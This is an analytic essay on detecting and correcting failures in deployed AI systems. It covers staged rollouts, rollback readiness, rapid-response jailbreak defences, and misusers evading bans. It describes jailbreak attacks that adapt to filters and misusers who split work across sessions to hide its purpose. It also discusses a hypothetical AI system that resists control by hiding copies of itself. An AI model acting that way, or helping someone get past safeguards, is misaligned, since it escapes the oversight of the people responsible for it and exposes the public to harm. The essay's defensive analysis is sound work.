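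In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, though a citation requires someone to report the violation and the authorities to act on it.

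An installed correction ends the response time only if it works. Waymo installed its correction eight weeks after the first known case. If the same fault was still causing violations in January, the response time was at least 16 weeks. The remote worker's mistake may be a separate failure, and investigators have not yet determined the cause.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks how anyone can trust a company's next claim to have fixed a problem after what seem to be two failed fixes. One answer is to agree beforehand on what would count as success. For example, about 300 consecutive encounters with stopped school buses without a violation would give 95% confidence that the cars were passing fewer than one bus in 100.

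Austin ISD also demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours until the problem was solved. A restriction like this can take effect before anyone understands the fault. Waymo later took this approach with two other problems. In a recall report about construction zones, Waymo (2026) says it restricted driving on freeways until it could find and address the causes. After some cars drove into standing water, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while developing a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

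### Code that runs only in an emergency

Famous failures are weak evidence of how often recovery causes the damage. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) looked at the question more systematically by studying 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used programs that store and process data across many machines. In 48 of those failures, most or all users lost service or data.

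In 92% of the 48 catastrophic failures, the program detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. In 35% of the failures, the mistake in the error-handling code was trivial. Some of this code was empty or only recorded the error, some shut down the whole system in response to a vague warning, and some still contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". Simple tests of the error-handling code could easily have exposed the faults behind 58% of the failures.

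The study excludes errors that the error-handling code dealt with successfully, so the 92% figure does not mean that such code nearly always fails. But these were mature programs, designed to survive the loss of individual machines, and their developers had still neglected the code that runs only when something breaks. Anyone judging a detect-and-revert claim should therefore ask to see tests of the rollback software itself.

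A developer can also let AI carry out the repair, which saves time but may spread the damage. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced five kinds of fault into a test version of a social network and let a language model choose the repairs. When the model acted directly, service recovered within five minutes in 64% of trials, but the repairs degraded about 26% of the parts that had been working. They then had software try each repair on an imitation of the network and send the riskier ones to a person. The recovery rate rose to 87%, and the share of working parts degraded fell to 5%.

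The software decides which repairs need a person by calculating

rollback confidence = 1 − (predicted damage ÷ worst predicted damage) × (1 − reversibility)

Restoring earlier settings has a reversibility of 0.9, and restarting a program has one of 0.1. If each is likely to do half as much damage as the worst repair under consideration, their scores are 0.95 and 0.55. With the usual threshold of 0.6, the software restores the settings automatically but asks a person before restarting the program. Raising the threshold makes the software more cautious, so it asks a person about more repairs.

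| Result | Threshold of 0.3 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 12% | Under 2% |
| Recovery rate | 94% | 65% |
| Share of repairs sent to a person | 5% | 80% |

The right threshold depends on the time budget and on how quickly a person can respond. If a failure does serious harm every minute and the engineer on duty takes an hour to answer, sending 80% of repairs to that engineer may do more harm than the repairs would.

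The formula compares each repair only with the others proposed for the same incident, so a very damaging repair can get a high score if another proposal is much worse. A developer using this method should also set an absolute limit on the damage that an automatic repair may risk. The results come from one small test network, so they show that caution has a downside but not how large it would be for another company.

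### What an AI developer must have ready

Besides the corrections described earlier, a developer can limit how often people use the model or prohibit certain uses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining these tools to suit the failure. For example, the company whose model gave wrong medicine doses would only need to switch off answers about doses. A developer who has prepared only a complete shutdown is likely to hesitate before using it.

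A rollback also needs a safe earlier version. The previous model may have the same fault, particularly if both models learned it from the same data. It may also be vulnerable to a jailbreak that the developer has blocked only in the new one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include the option of withdrawing several versions at once when it is unclear whether a rollback would solve the problem.

Somebody with the authority to act must be on duty at all hours. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that one team own the whole process. Some corrections could start automatically when failures develop too fast for people to respond. The chat company spent 19 hours investigating and deciding after it received the pharmacist's letter. If a line in the staff manual had allowed the support worker to switch off answers about doses within an hour, about 129 people would have received a wrong dose instead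 of 220. That would be a large improvement, though still over the company's limit of 50.

Reverting to the old model also requires enough servers to run it. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and its new model keeps 800 busy. If the old model needs twice as much computing for each answer, restoring it for everyone would take 1,600 servers. The company could serve only about 62% of its usual demand, so it should decide beforehand which users would get priority. A drill held when few people are using the service would not reveal the shortage.

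According to O'Brien and colleagues, shutting down a model could break products that other businesses have built on it and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They suggest that developers reserve the right to restrict the model in their contracts with customers, and arrange fallbacks, such as a less capable model or human staff, for customers whose work affects safety. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent customers. A company may be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have used for a year.

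The developer also has to withstand a backlash from users when it withdraws a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to regard GPT-4o as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had removed it to simplify the product, so the reversal does not show that the company would give in if safety were at stake, and it had rolled back the flattering version that April. But if a model harms people by making them dependent on it, the people it harms most may also protest most strongly when it is removed.

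### When the correction does the damage

Containing a more serious failure could itself be a disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers how governments might respond to AI systems that nobody controls. Closing a single data centre or less would be enough to contain the mildest incidents. More serious ones might require cutting off networks, and the worst might require shutting down electricity, which would harm billions of people by disrupting medical care and supplies of food and water.

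For accidental failures, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and that people can quickly reset. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. If the circuit breaker fails, it should disconnect the system. That is a good default for an agent that trades shares, but a hospital that relies on AI to monitor patients would first need another way to do so.

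An AI system that is actively resisting control needs a different response, because it might hide copies of itself and start again when people restore the network. Gruetzemacher therefore wants authorities to eliminate the threat before they relax any of the measures, though this could make the shutdown much longer and more harmful.

A calculation shows why preparing for a shutdown matters even if the developer never orders one. Suppose one alert in ten is genuine, and acting on a genuine alert would prevent harm to 50 people. Shutting down after every alert prevents harm to five people per alert on average. If each shutdown harms two people, the developer should act on every alert. If so many hospitals depend on the model that each shutdown harms ten, the developer should wait for better evidence. More people will then be harmed whenever an alert is genuine. Giving the hospitals a backup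 would make it reasonable to act sooner.

Gruetzemacher similarly expects governments to be more willing to order emergency measures if they know society can cope with them. His framework is a proposal for events that have never happened, and it does not cover how to detect or verify them.

### The regress objection

A critic could object that if a developer needs a recovery mechanism because its model may fail, and that mechanism may fail too, then the developer needs a second mechanism to back up the first, and so on without end. If nobody can be confident in the model, it is hard to see why anyone should be confident in the last mechanism in the chain.

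In 2024, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the assurance of critical software, replied that engineers cannot understand an AI model thoroughly but can guard it with simpler systems that they do understand. The chain can therefore end with a mechanism simple enough to assure directly.

A switch that turns off medical answers, for example, does only one thing, so the company can try it every week on a test copy of the service and check that the answers stop. If the tests resemble a real emergency, 29 successes in a row would let the company be 95% confident that the switch fails less than 10% of the time, and 299 would lower that limit to 1%. The company cannot get equally good evidence about the model, because people can ask it endless different questions and a failure found in real use may already have hurt someone.

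Engineers can sometimes prove that a recovery will work. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, consider a car that an AI system normally drives. A monitor regularly checks how dangerous the situation is and, if necessary, hands control to a simpler system for which there is strong evidence of safety. To show that this works, engineers have to prove that the monitor checks often enough not to miss a dangerous situation, and that the simpler system can return the car to low risk within a stated time without passing through the most dangerous state.

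Suppose the car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at a steady 10 metres a second and needs 6.25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, the car could be 16 metres from the crossing at one check and 6 metres away at the next, which is too late to stop. If it checks ten times a second, the car moves one metre between checks. Braking as soon as a check shows the car less than 7.5 metres away will then always stop it in time.

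Nigam and Talcott used software to generate proofs of this kind for two traffic situations. The proofs hold only under the conditions engineers specify. In one situation, a pedestrian walks across the road at a constant speed, so the proof would not cover a case like the Cruise crash, in which another car threw a woman into the lane.

The reply to the regress objection also works only if the final fallback is simple. A fixed message telling customers to ask a pharmacist would be simple enough, but the previous version of the chat model would not, because nobody can fully understand that model either. A developer who plans to roll back should therefore have a simpler way to stop the service if the old version fails too.

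Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards cannot be simple, since a guard that has to recognise pedestrians may need AI. The chat company has the same difficulty. It can easily turn off medical answers, but it is hard to recognise a wrong dose among ten million conversations.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed that each step in an assurance argument be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The chat company's argument would need at least four premises: that someone notices the wrong doses early enough, that the person on duty uses the switch in time, that the switch works, and that using it does no serious harm. Weekly tests of the switch support only the third premise. Even with a perfect switch, hundreds of people could receive a wrong dose before anyone noticed, as calculated earlier.

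## Random faults and misusers who adapt

Most of the calculations so far treat failures as accidents, such as the chat assistant giving a wrong dose in one conversation in 100,000. But people cause other failures deliberately. An adaptive misuser looks for weaknesses in a system and changes method when the developer fixes one, so a failure rate measured on ordinary use is a poor guide to what that person can achieve.

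### Why the failure rate does not carry over

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 requests for dangerous help, picked at random from those that users have sent, and the model wrongly answers one. For people who send similar requests, the failure rate is about one in 10,000. But a misuser can keep trying different requests until one works. If each attempt has the same one-in-10,000 chance of working, a program that makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one request that works. The misuser can then reuse that request, and the model will wrongly answer it almost every time.

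Misusers also choose what to ask for. A random fault can hit any conversation, and most conversations are harmless, but someone who has got past the safeguards will ask for the most damaging help they can use. Christiano's bound, described earlier, uses the worst possible decision instead of the average one. That can seem too cautious for accidents, but it suits misuse because misusers are trying to bring about the worst decision.

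The pharmacist wrote to the company because the answer was wrong, but a misuser who gets the answer they wanted has no reason to complain, so complaints also won't reveal the failure. Monitoring software may still catch it, but its detection sensitivity may be far lower for misuse than for accidents.

An accidental fault starts doing harm as soon as people use the faulty model. But a misuser can find a weakness and wait months to exploit it, leaving little evidence in the developer's records until then. Misusers can also share a weakness with people who could never have found it themselves, and the harm may then double daily, as in the earlier example.

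A misuser looks for a way around a correction, and each blocked attempt reveals something about what the filter detects. Accidental faults, such as wrong doses, do not adapt in this way. A developer that has permanently corrected ten accidental faults therefore has little evidence that its next correction will hold against someone who tries a different method after being blocked.

### How long a weakness stays open

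Suppose that a new weakness appears 30 days after the developer closed the last one, and that the developer takes 3 days to close it. The system is then open for

3 ÷ (30 + 3) = 9% of the time

If misusers started work on random days, 91% would fail. But a misuser can check every day and start when a weakness appears. Weaknesses appear about 11 times a year, and a misuser can finish a two-day project during one of them, but not a 14-day project.

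The misuser can still finish the longer project by working across several openings, stopping when the developer closes one weakness and resuming when the next appears. This table shows how long each project would take from the first opening, assuming the misuser loses no work between openings.

| Time to close a weakness | Share of time open | Project needing 2 days | Project needing 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
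| 10 days | 25% | 2 days | 44 days |
| 3 days | 9% | 2 days | 134 days |
| 1 day | 3% | 32 days | 404 days |

Closing weaknesses in one day instead of ten delays the long project by almost a year, but the short one by only a month.

A misuser can avoid the wait by saving up weaknesses. If the developer learns of a weakness only when someone uses it, a misuser who has collected five can use them one after another and work for 15 days without a break. The misuser would finish the 14-day project even though the developer met its three-day target all five times.

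Three days is also only the average time to close an opening. If closing times are distributed like the gaps between random events, about 1% of openings last 14 days or longer. With 11 openings a year, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one lasts that long. The longest opening on record therefore matters as well as the average when judging a detect-and-revert claim.

Like any response time, the three days include the time the developer took to learn of the weakness. The safety case with a one-month deadline, described earlier, also depends on whether the developer corrects a weakness before misusers can finish.

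### The Rapid Response experiment

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) carried out the founding experiment on how well a developer can close a weakness after seeing it once. They noted that no defence had made a language model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that people had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block every attack of the same kind.

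Researchers tested six known jailbreaking strategies on the models GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A separate filter checked each request before the model answered it. The researchers gave this defence a few successful examples of each strategy, let it adapt, and measured how often new attacks succeeded. The new attacks included some of the same kind as the examples and some variants that the defence had not seen, to imitate misusers who modify a method once it stops working.

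A handful of examples is too few to train a filter, so another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using them, and retraining the filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, retraining cut the success rate of attacks more than 240-fold for the same kind of attack and more than 15-fold for the variants. About 12% of attacks got past the filter when it was retrained without the imitations, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set.

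A filter could stop every attack by refusing every request, so the researchers also tested it on harmless requests from real conversations. Refusals rose only slightly with the best method. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because the filter was trained on harmless requests from the same collection. It might refuse more harmless requests on a service with different users.

The 15-fold fall is impressive, but a persistent misuser can make many attempts. Suppose an attack works on 30% of requests before the correction and 2% after it. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times after the correction still has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The correction is more of an obstacle to a project that needs 100 answers, because the misuser now has to make about 5,000 requests instead of 333, which gives the developer many more chances to notice.

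According to Peng and colleagues, relying on rapid response requires the developer to discover a jailbreak before malicious people exploit it and to update the system quickly. The failures also have to be low-stakes, because rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause substantial harm. It is likely to work better if a misuser needs a long series of answers, or if people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous.

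The experiment tested the correction but did not test detection, because it assumed that someone could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it. The researchers had also chosen the variants in advance, so nobody studied the retrained filter and designed an attack against it. They acknowledge that misusers who learn how the method works might be able to get past the filter.

### Attackers who study the defence

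Later researchers have tested defences against attackers who know about them, with mostly discouraging results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested four detectors that look for warning signs inside the model, each against an attack designed to defeat it, and one of them caught almost nothing.

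Filters that never change do badly even against attacks not designed to beat them. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a widely used filter caught only 12% to 50% of harmful requests, depending on which of three unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak the researchers used. A high score on familiar attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

Some protection can survive adaptation. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports a second test of a guard for AI agents, in which attackers could adapt to the finished version. In the category where the guard helped most, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time, down from 43.3% with no guard. In the hardest category, they succeeded 43.3% of the time, down from 53.3%. An average over all the categories would understate the danger for a developer whose most serious risk lay in the hardest one. The attackers also had only three rounds to improve, and a determined misuser can take more.

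A developer should therefore report results from people who knew the defence and tried to beat it, and repeat the test after each correction. Otherwise the developer will know only that it has blocked the methods it has already seen.

### Rapid response in 2026

Rapid response has since moved from the laboratory into commercial products. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of them work. When the filter misses a new kind of jailbreak or harmful request, AI agents write new training examples, check them and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system resolved 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The manual process had handled three or four a month.

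In the exposure model, cutting the time to close a weakness from three days to one reduces the share of time it is open from 9% to 3%. But the 16 to 24 hours start only after Sangfor's staff have confirmed a threat. For a new jailbreak, they first collect at least 30 examples from sources such as customer reports, their own exercises and security forums. If that takes two weeks, the weakness is open for about 15 days, which is just long enough for someone to finish a 14-day project.

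The system also searches for groups of unusual conversations, to catch harmful subjects that are new to the filter. It alerts staff once a group reaches 30 conversations, so a misuser who needs only a few answers may finish before the alert.

OpenAI takes a similar approach with Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. According to Fortune (2025), the company accepts that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and relies partly on a "rapid response loop". OpenAI updated the browser after finding a new class of attacks through its own automated testing. A developer that finds a weakness first can fix it without exposing users, which is much better than reacting quickly to real misuse. But the developer cannot know which weaknesses misusers have found and its testers have missed.

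For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing do not work again, and has trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. The checks address one way a correction can fail, when a later update accidentally reopens an old weakness.

### The case for the defenders

Defenders have several advantages that the laboratory tests leave out. Many people who look for jailbreaks are curious, or want a reward for reporting them. Peng and colleagues suggest that monitoring works especially well if most discoverers are benevolent and use methods similar to those of malicious people. Suppose ten people independently find the same weakness, each equally likely to find it first, and nine report it immediately while one misuses it. The misuser comes first one time in ten, which is still about once a year if there are 11 weaknesses a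 year. Honest reports also make it harder to save up weaknesses, because someone else may report one before the misuser is ready to use it.

A developer can also check users' identities and ban them, obstacles that a researcher attacking a filter in a laboratory does not face. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* argues that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse without making any single model resistant to jailbreaks. The company would offer advanced help with biology only to people who had shown identification such as a passport. Several AI monitors would check their requests, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught and report suspected bioterrorists to the police.

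This plan works because a misuser has to avoid detection every time. Suppose that making a biological weapon takes 100 requests, and the company has a 5% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of catching the misuser before the end is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

If ten requests were enough, the figure would be only 40%. Redwood Research thinks so few requests probably would not help much, but acknowledges that this may be a crux.

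Independence between requests matters just as much. The company might catch 5% of misusers on their first request and have no chance of catching the rest, because its monitors never recognise their method. A test with one request from each misuser would still show a sensitivity of 5%, but 95 out of 100 misusers would complete their projects. Redwood Research hopes to avoid this by using varied monitors and banning people before they have made many attempts. It also proposes a test in which experts on biology and AI attempt about 50 different dangerous requests and should very probably get caught. This is the right test because it measures the chance of catching a person, which matters more here than the chance of catching a request.

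Even a 99.4% chance of stopping a misuser would not be enough if many people tried, because about one in 200 would succeed. Redwood Research therefore suggests a limit on the number of attempts. If the police had more than three open investigations into people trying to make biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable. This rule specifies in advance what would make the company stop, which a promise to respond quickly does not.

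Serious projects may also take months, for example when someone needs repeated advice and has to do laboratory work between questions. In the exposure model, a developer has a good chance of interrupting such projects. Large-scale hacking gives the developer a different advantage, because criminals already know how to hack and AI mainly makes their labour cheaper. Redwood Research estimates that a company might keep the damage below $100 million by letting no more than 100,000 harmful requests through. It could miss many requests and still meet that limit, although the victims of those attacks would suffer the losses.

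### What misusers did after a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how these advantages work in practice. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Bans often caused only a short interruption. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that secretly gave researchers in unsupported countries access to its model, Claude. Some of the researchers were working on ways to make a virus more transmissible, though Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was using subscriptions under new identities. It also changed the platform to use more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic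 to a second group of accounts.

Identity checks cannot stop someone who misuses another person's account, because they verify the account's owner. An activist spent a month attacking European political organisations with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

Not all serious projects take months. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The same criminal network used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. Even a developer who closed every weakness within a day would leave time for eight three-hour attacks.

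AI can also help misusers adapt faster. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, to rewrite the software until it went undetected. If AI let people find a new way past a model's safeguards after 3 days instead of 30, and the developer took 3 days to close each one, the system would be open half the time instead of 9% of the time. To get back to 9%, the developer would have to close each weakness in about seven hours.

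A ban also cannot take back what a misuser has already gained. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and split the work across sessions to hide its purpose. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. It had also test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

The same report contains good evidence for the defenders. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because its filters blocked such work on the others. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's best-protected public model, gave up, and switched to models with weaker safeguards. Apart from cases of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models. These successes came mainly from safeguards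 that worked during the conversation, and much less from later bans. The safeguards also pushed some misusers towards other models instead of stopping them.

Nobody can work out from these cases how often detection succeeds, because Anthropic chose notable examples and a misuser who hid successfully would not appear in the report. Someone who gave up after a ban might not appear either, so the report may also understate how well bans work. But it shows that a developer should measure how long a misuser stays away after a ban, as well as how quickly the developer can close an account.

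### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also make the model itself less able to help a misuser, which works even if nobody detects the misuse. This protection is particularly important for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot restrict or withdraw those copies as it could a hosted model. Hadley (2026) draws this contrast in *Guardrails Under Test*.

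Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Decoder, British and American government institutes had found that the safeguards on an earlier model, Kimi K3, did not block requests for help with cyberattacks. For the new model, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general programming tasks. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which let it measure their effect.

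In the test, each version had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, the released version on 81%, and their predecessor, Kimi K3, on 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

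A model that is good at programming apparently doesn't need much special material to learn how to attack programs. Redwood Research had expected this, and thought a company probably could not keep its main model from being capable of cybercrime. It was more hopeful about biology, where a developer could leave virology and related subjects out of the training data and then check that the model knew little about them. A company whose customers don't need help with biology could release only that version. Otherwise, it would need a second model for approved users, with all the monitoring described above.

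Moonshot defends the release by saying that its model is still worse at hacking than the best hosted models, and that open access helps people defend old software. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the model harmless. Maier observes that 81% is a high success rate for a model that anyone can download. People who have the weights can also train the model further, and might restore what Moonshot removed.

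On a hosted model, users cannot restore the removed material unless the company lets them train the model. The developer can also measure what the model has lost before anyone uses it, so removal can provide confidence before release, which a promise to catch misusers cannot. The tests have to include people who try hard to draw out the missing knowledge, because a model may fail to answer a simple question and still help someone who asks in a different way.

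Removal can make fast correction more effective by lengthening the misuser's project. If a two-day project now takes five days, it no longer fits into a three-day opening. The misuser would have to wait for another weakness, which would give the developer a month to find out who was behind the first attempt. But a three-hour cyberattack that took four times as long would still fit into the opening, because it would take only half a day.

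## Earning confidence through limited exposure

If one stage of a rollout passes without a serious failure, that is some evidence that the model is safe, and the developer could use it to justify a larger stage. Researchers who study critical software have worked out how much confidence is warranted at each step. Their method needs both a safety case, which gives some confidence before release, and operating experience, which adds to it.

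### What a clean record proves

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as an aircraft or a railway requires. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent use, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A developer who has seen *n* uses without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, but cannot claim a lower rate from that record alone.

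For example, 300,000 conversations without a wrong medicine dose would support an upper limit of one wrong dose per 100,000 conversations, assuming someone would have noticed any wrong dose. If only 0.8% of wrong doses raise an alert, as the chat company's experience suggested, 300,000 conversations without an alert support a limit of only one in 800.

The amount of failure-free operation needed to show safety becomes impractical when disasters are rare. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a company would have to drive a self-driving car 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Aircraft makers have a stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

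Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for some time without failing. That observer should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give it an even chance of running another billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less, because the common faults appear first. In one military-style command and control system, testers increased the total running time almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company that runs 5,000 copies of such a system would see an error from each of those faults about once a year.

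### Adding what was known before release

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. It normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify for a new system. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) requires only one such belief, the probability *θ* that the system is free of the fault in question. The fault is present with probability 1 − *θ*, in which case it causes failures at an unknown rate *q*.

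If the fault is present, let *y* be the chance that the system nevertheless survives *n* uses, which is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that it survives *n* uses and then fails within the next *n* is *y* × (1 − *y*). A frequent fault would probably have appeared in the first *n* uses, and a very rare one probably won't appear in the next *n* either. The product is largest when *y* is one half, which makes it one quarter. So, whatever the failure rate,

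chance of surviving *n* uses and then failing within the next *n* ≤ (1 − *θ*) ÷ 4

If the developer is 90% confident before release that the fault is absent, this chance is at most 2.5%. Without that confidence, it could be 25%.

The first uses have no record behind them, so the limit is 1 − *θ*, or 10% for the more confident developer. A failure in those uses should therefore be tolerable. The chat company could first send its new model's answers about medicine to pharmacists, who would check each one before a customer saw it.

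These limits apply to a plan that the developer makes before starting. A developer who has completed *n* uses and is deciding whether to continue needs the probability of a failure given that none has happened so far. In the worst case, the chance of a failure in the next *n* uses is 2.6% if *θ* is 0.9 and 17% if *θ* is 0.5. If *θ* is 0, there is no useful limit, because the system may have a fault that often causes failures and have avoided them so far by luck.

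Prior confidence also matters more than the strength of the safety claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, and thinks that if this is wrong, the rate is at worst one in 1,000. The risk on the first use could then be about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Claiming one failure in a trillion with the same confidence would hardly change the result. To reduce the risk, the developer has to make the claim less likely to be wrong.

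### How large the next stage can be

Littlewood and Strigini considered combining prior confidence with testing, but thought it would help only modestly. The later researchers made more progress by setting a more limited goal. They try to show that a system will probably be safe for the next period of limited use, not that it will be safe for its whole life. After that period, they repeat the calculation with the longer record.

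Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. A new type may have made only about 1,000 test flights, while the whole fleet may eventually make hundreds of millions. At first, the regulator needs enough confidence only for the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those aircraft fly safely, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. The paper presented this as a theory of what regulators do and proposed experiments to check it.

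The same calculation shows why a developer should widen a release gradually. This table gives the worst-case chance that a model has no failures in its uses so far and then fails in the next stage.

| Size of the next stage | *θ* = 0.9 | *θ* = 0.5 | *θ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uses, with no record | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 times all use so far | 8.2% | 41% | 82% |
| 5 times all use so far | 5.8% | 29% | 58% |
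| Equal to all use so far | 2.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

If a developer gives a model to 5% of users for a week, sees no failures, and then gives it to everyone for a week, the second stage is 20 times as large as the first. The first week therefore provides little reassurance about the second.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how long a developer can rely on a failure-free record. A developer who starts with 92% confidence that the fault is absent, and wants to be 95% confident of no failure, can allow about five times as much further use as there has been already. After a failure-free year with a constant number of users, that covers the next five years. If the developer adds the same number of users every month, it covers about 17 months, because each future month involves more use. If the number of users doubles every month, it covers less than three months, however long the failure-free record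 is.

Small stages limit the harm done while the company responds to an alert, and they give slower harms time to appear. They don't reduce the harm that occurs before the first alert.

The method also stops working after one failure, because the system then certainly has the fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when even one serious accident is a strong warning. By this standard, the first crash of the Boeing 737 MAX removed the basis for expanding the fleet, yet Boeing kept delivering aircraft.

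### Which AI failures this suits

Nobody can plausibly claim that a general chat model will never give a wrong answer about medicine. Bishop and colleagues face the same difficulty with self-driving cars on ordinary roads, and think their method suits these cars only in early operation. It works better for a vehicle with a simple task in a controlled place, such as a truck in a mine.

They suggest that a developer could instead claim a failure rate so low that it makes almost no difference over the period in question. That is hard for a service with ten million conversations a day. Keeping expected failures to 0.01 a month would require a rate no higher than one in 30 billion conversations.

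The claim is more believable for a simple guard, such as software that blocks any dose above the maximum in a pharmacy's reference list. The company would do better to accept that the model itself will sometimes fail, count the failures, and use the time budget to limit the harm.

The company also needs a reason to choose a particular *θ*. If it starts with no opinion about its development process and has used that process *n* times with success every time, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the chance of another success as

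(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Eight clean releases would therefore justify a *θ* of 0.9, but 0.99 would take 98. Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the new model resembles the earlier ones and that the earlier ones had no faults, which, as Strigini and Povyakalo point out, a developer never knows for certain. A developer who claims 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.5 understates the limit for the next stage by a factor of five.

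### When early users differ from later ones

A clean record is informative only if future use resembles past use. Suppose volunteers test the new chat model but ask about medicine only a tenth as often as other users do. For finding wrong doses, their 300,000 conversations are equivalent to about 30,000, so they support a limit of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000. If no volunteer asks about medicine, the conversations provide no evidence about wrong doses.

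This conflicts with consent, because informed volunteers are unlikely to be typical users. A developer could start with volunteers and ask them to cover the subjects where failures would be worst, then move to a random sample once the remaining risk is small enough. Neither group would reveal much about an adaptive misuser, who has no reason to show a new method during a trial.

Users also change their behaviour after release, which can make earlier evidence less relevant. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car with a safe winter record that will now drive in summer. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because bad conditions are less common. Even so, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving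 added less and less, because it could not settle whether summer is more dangerous.

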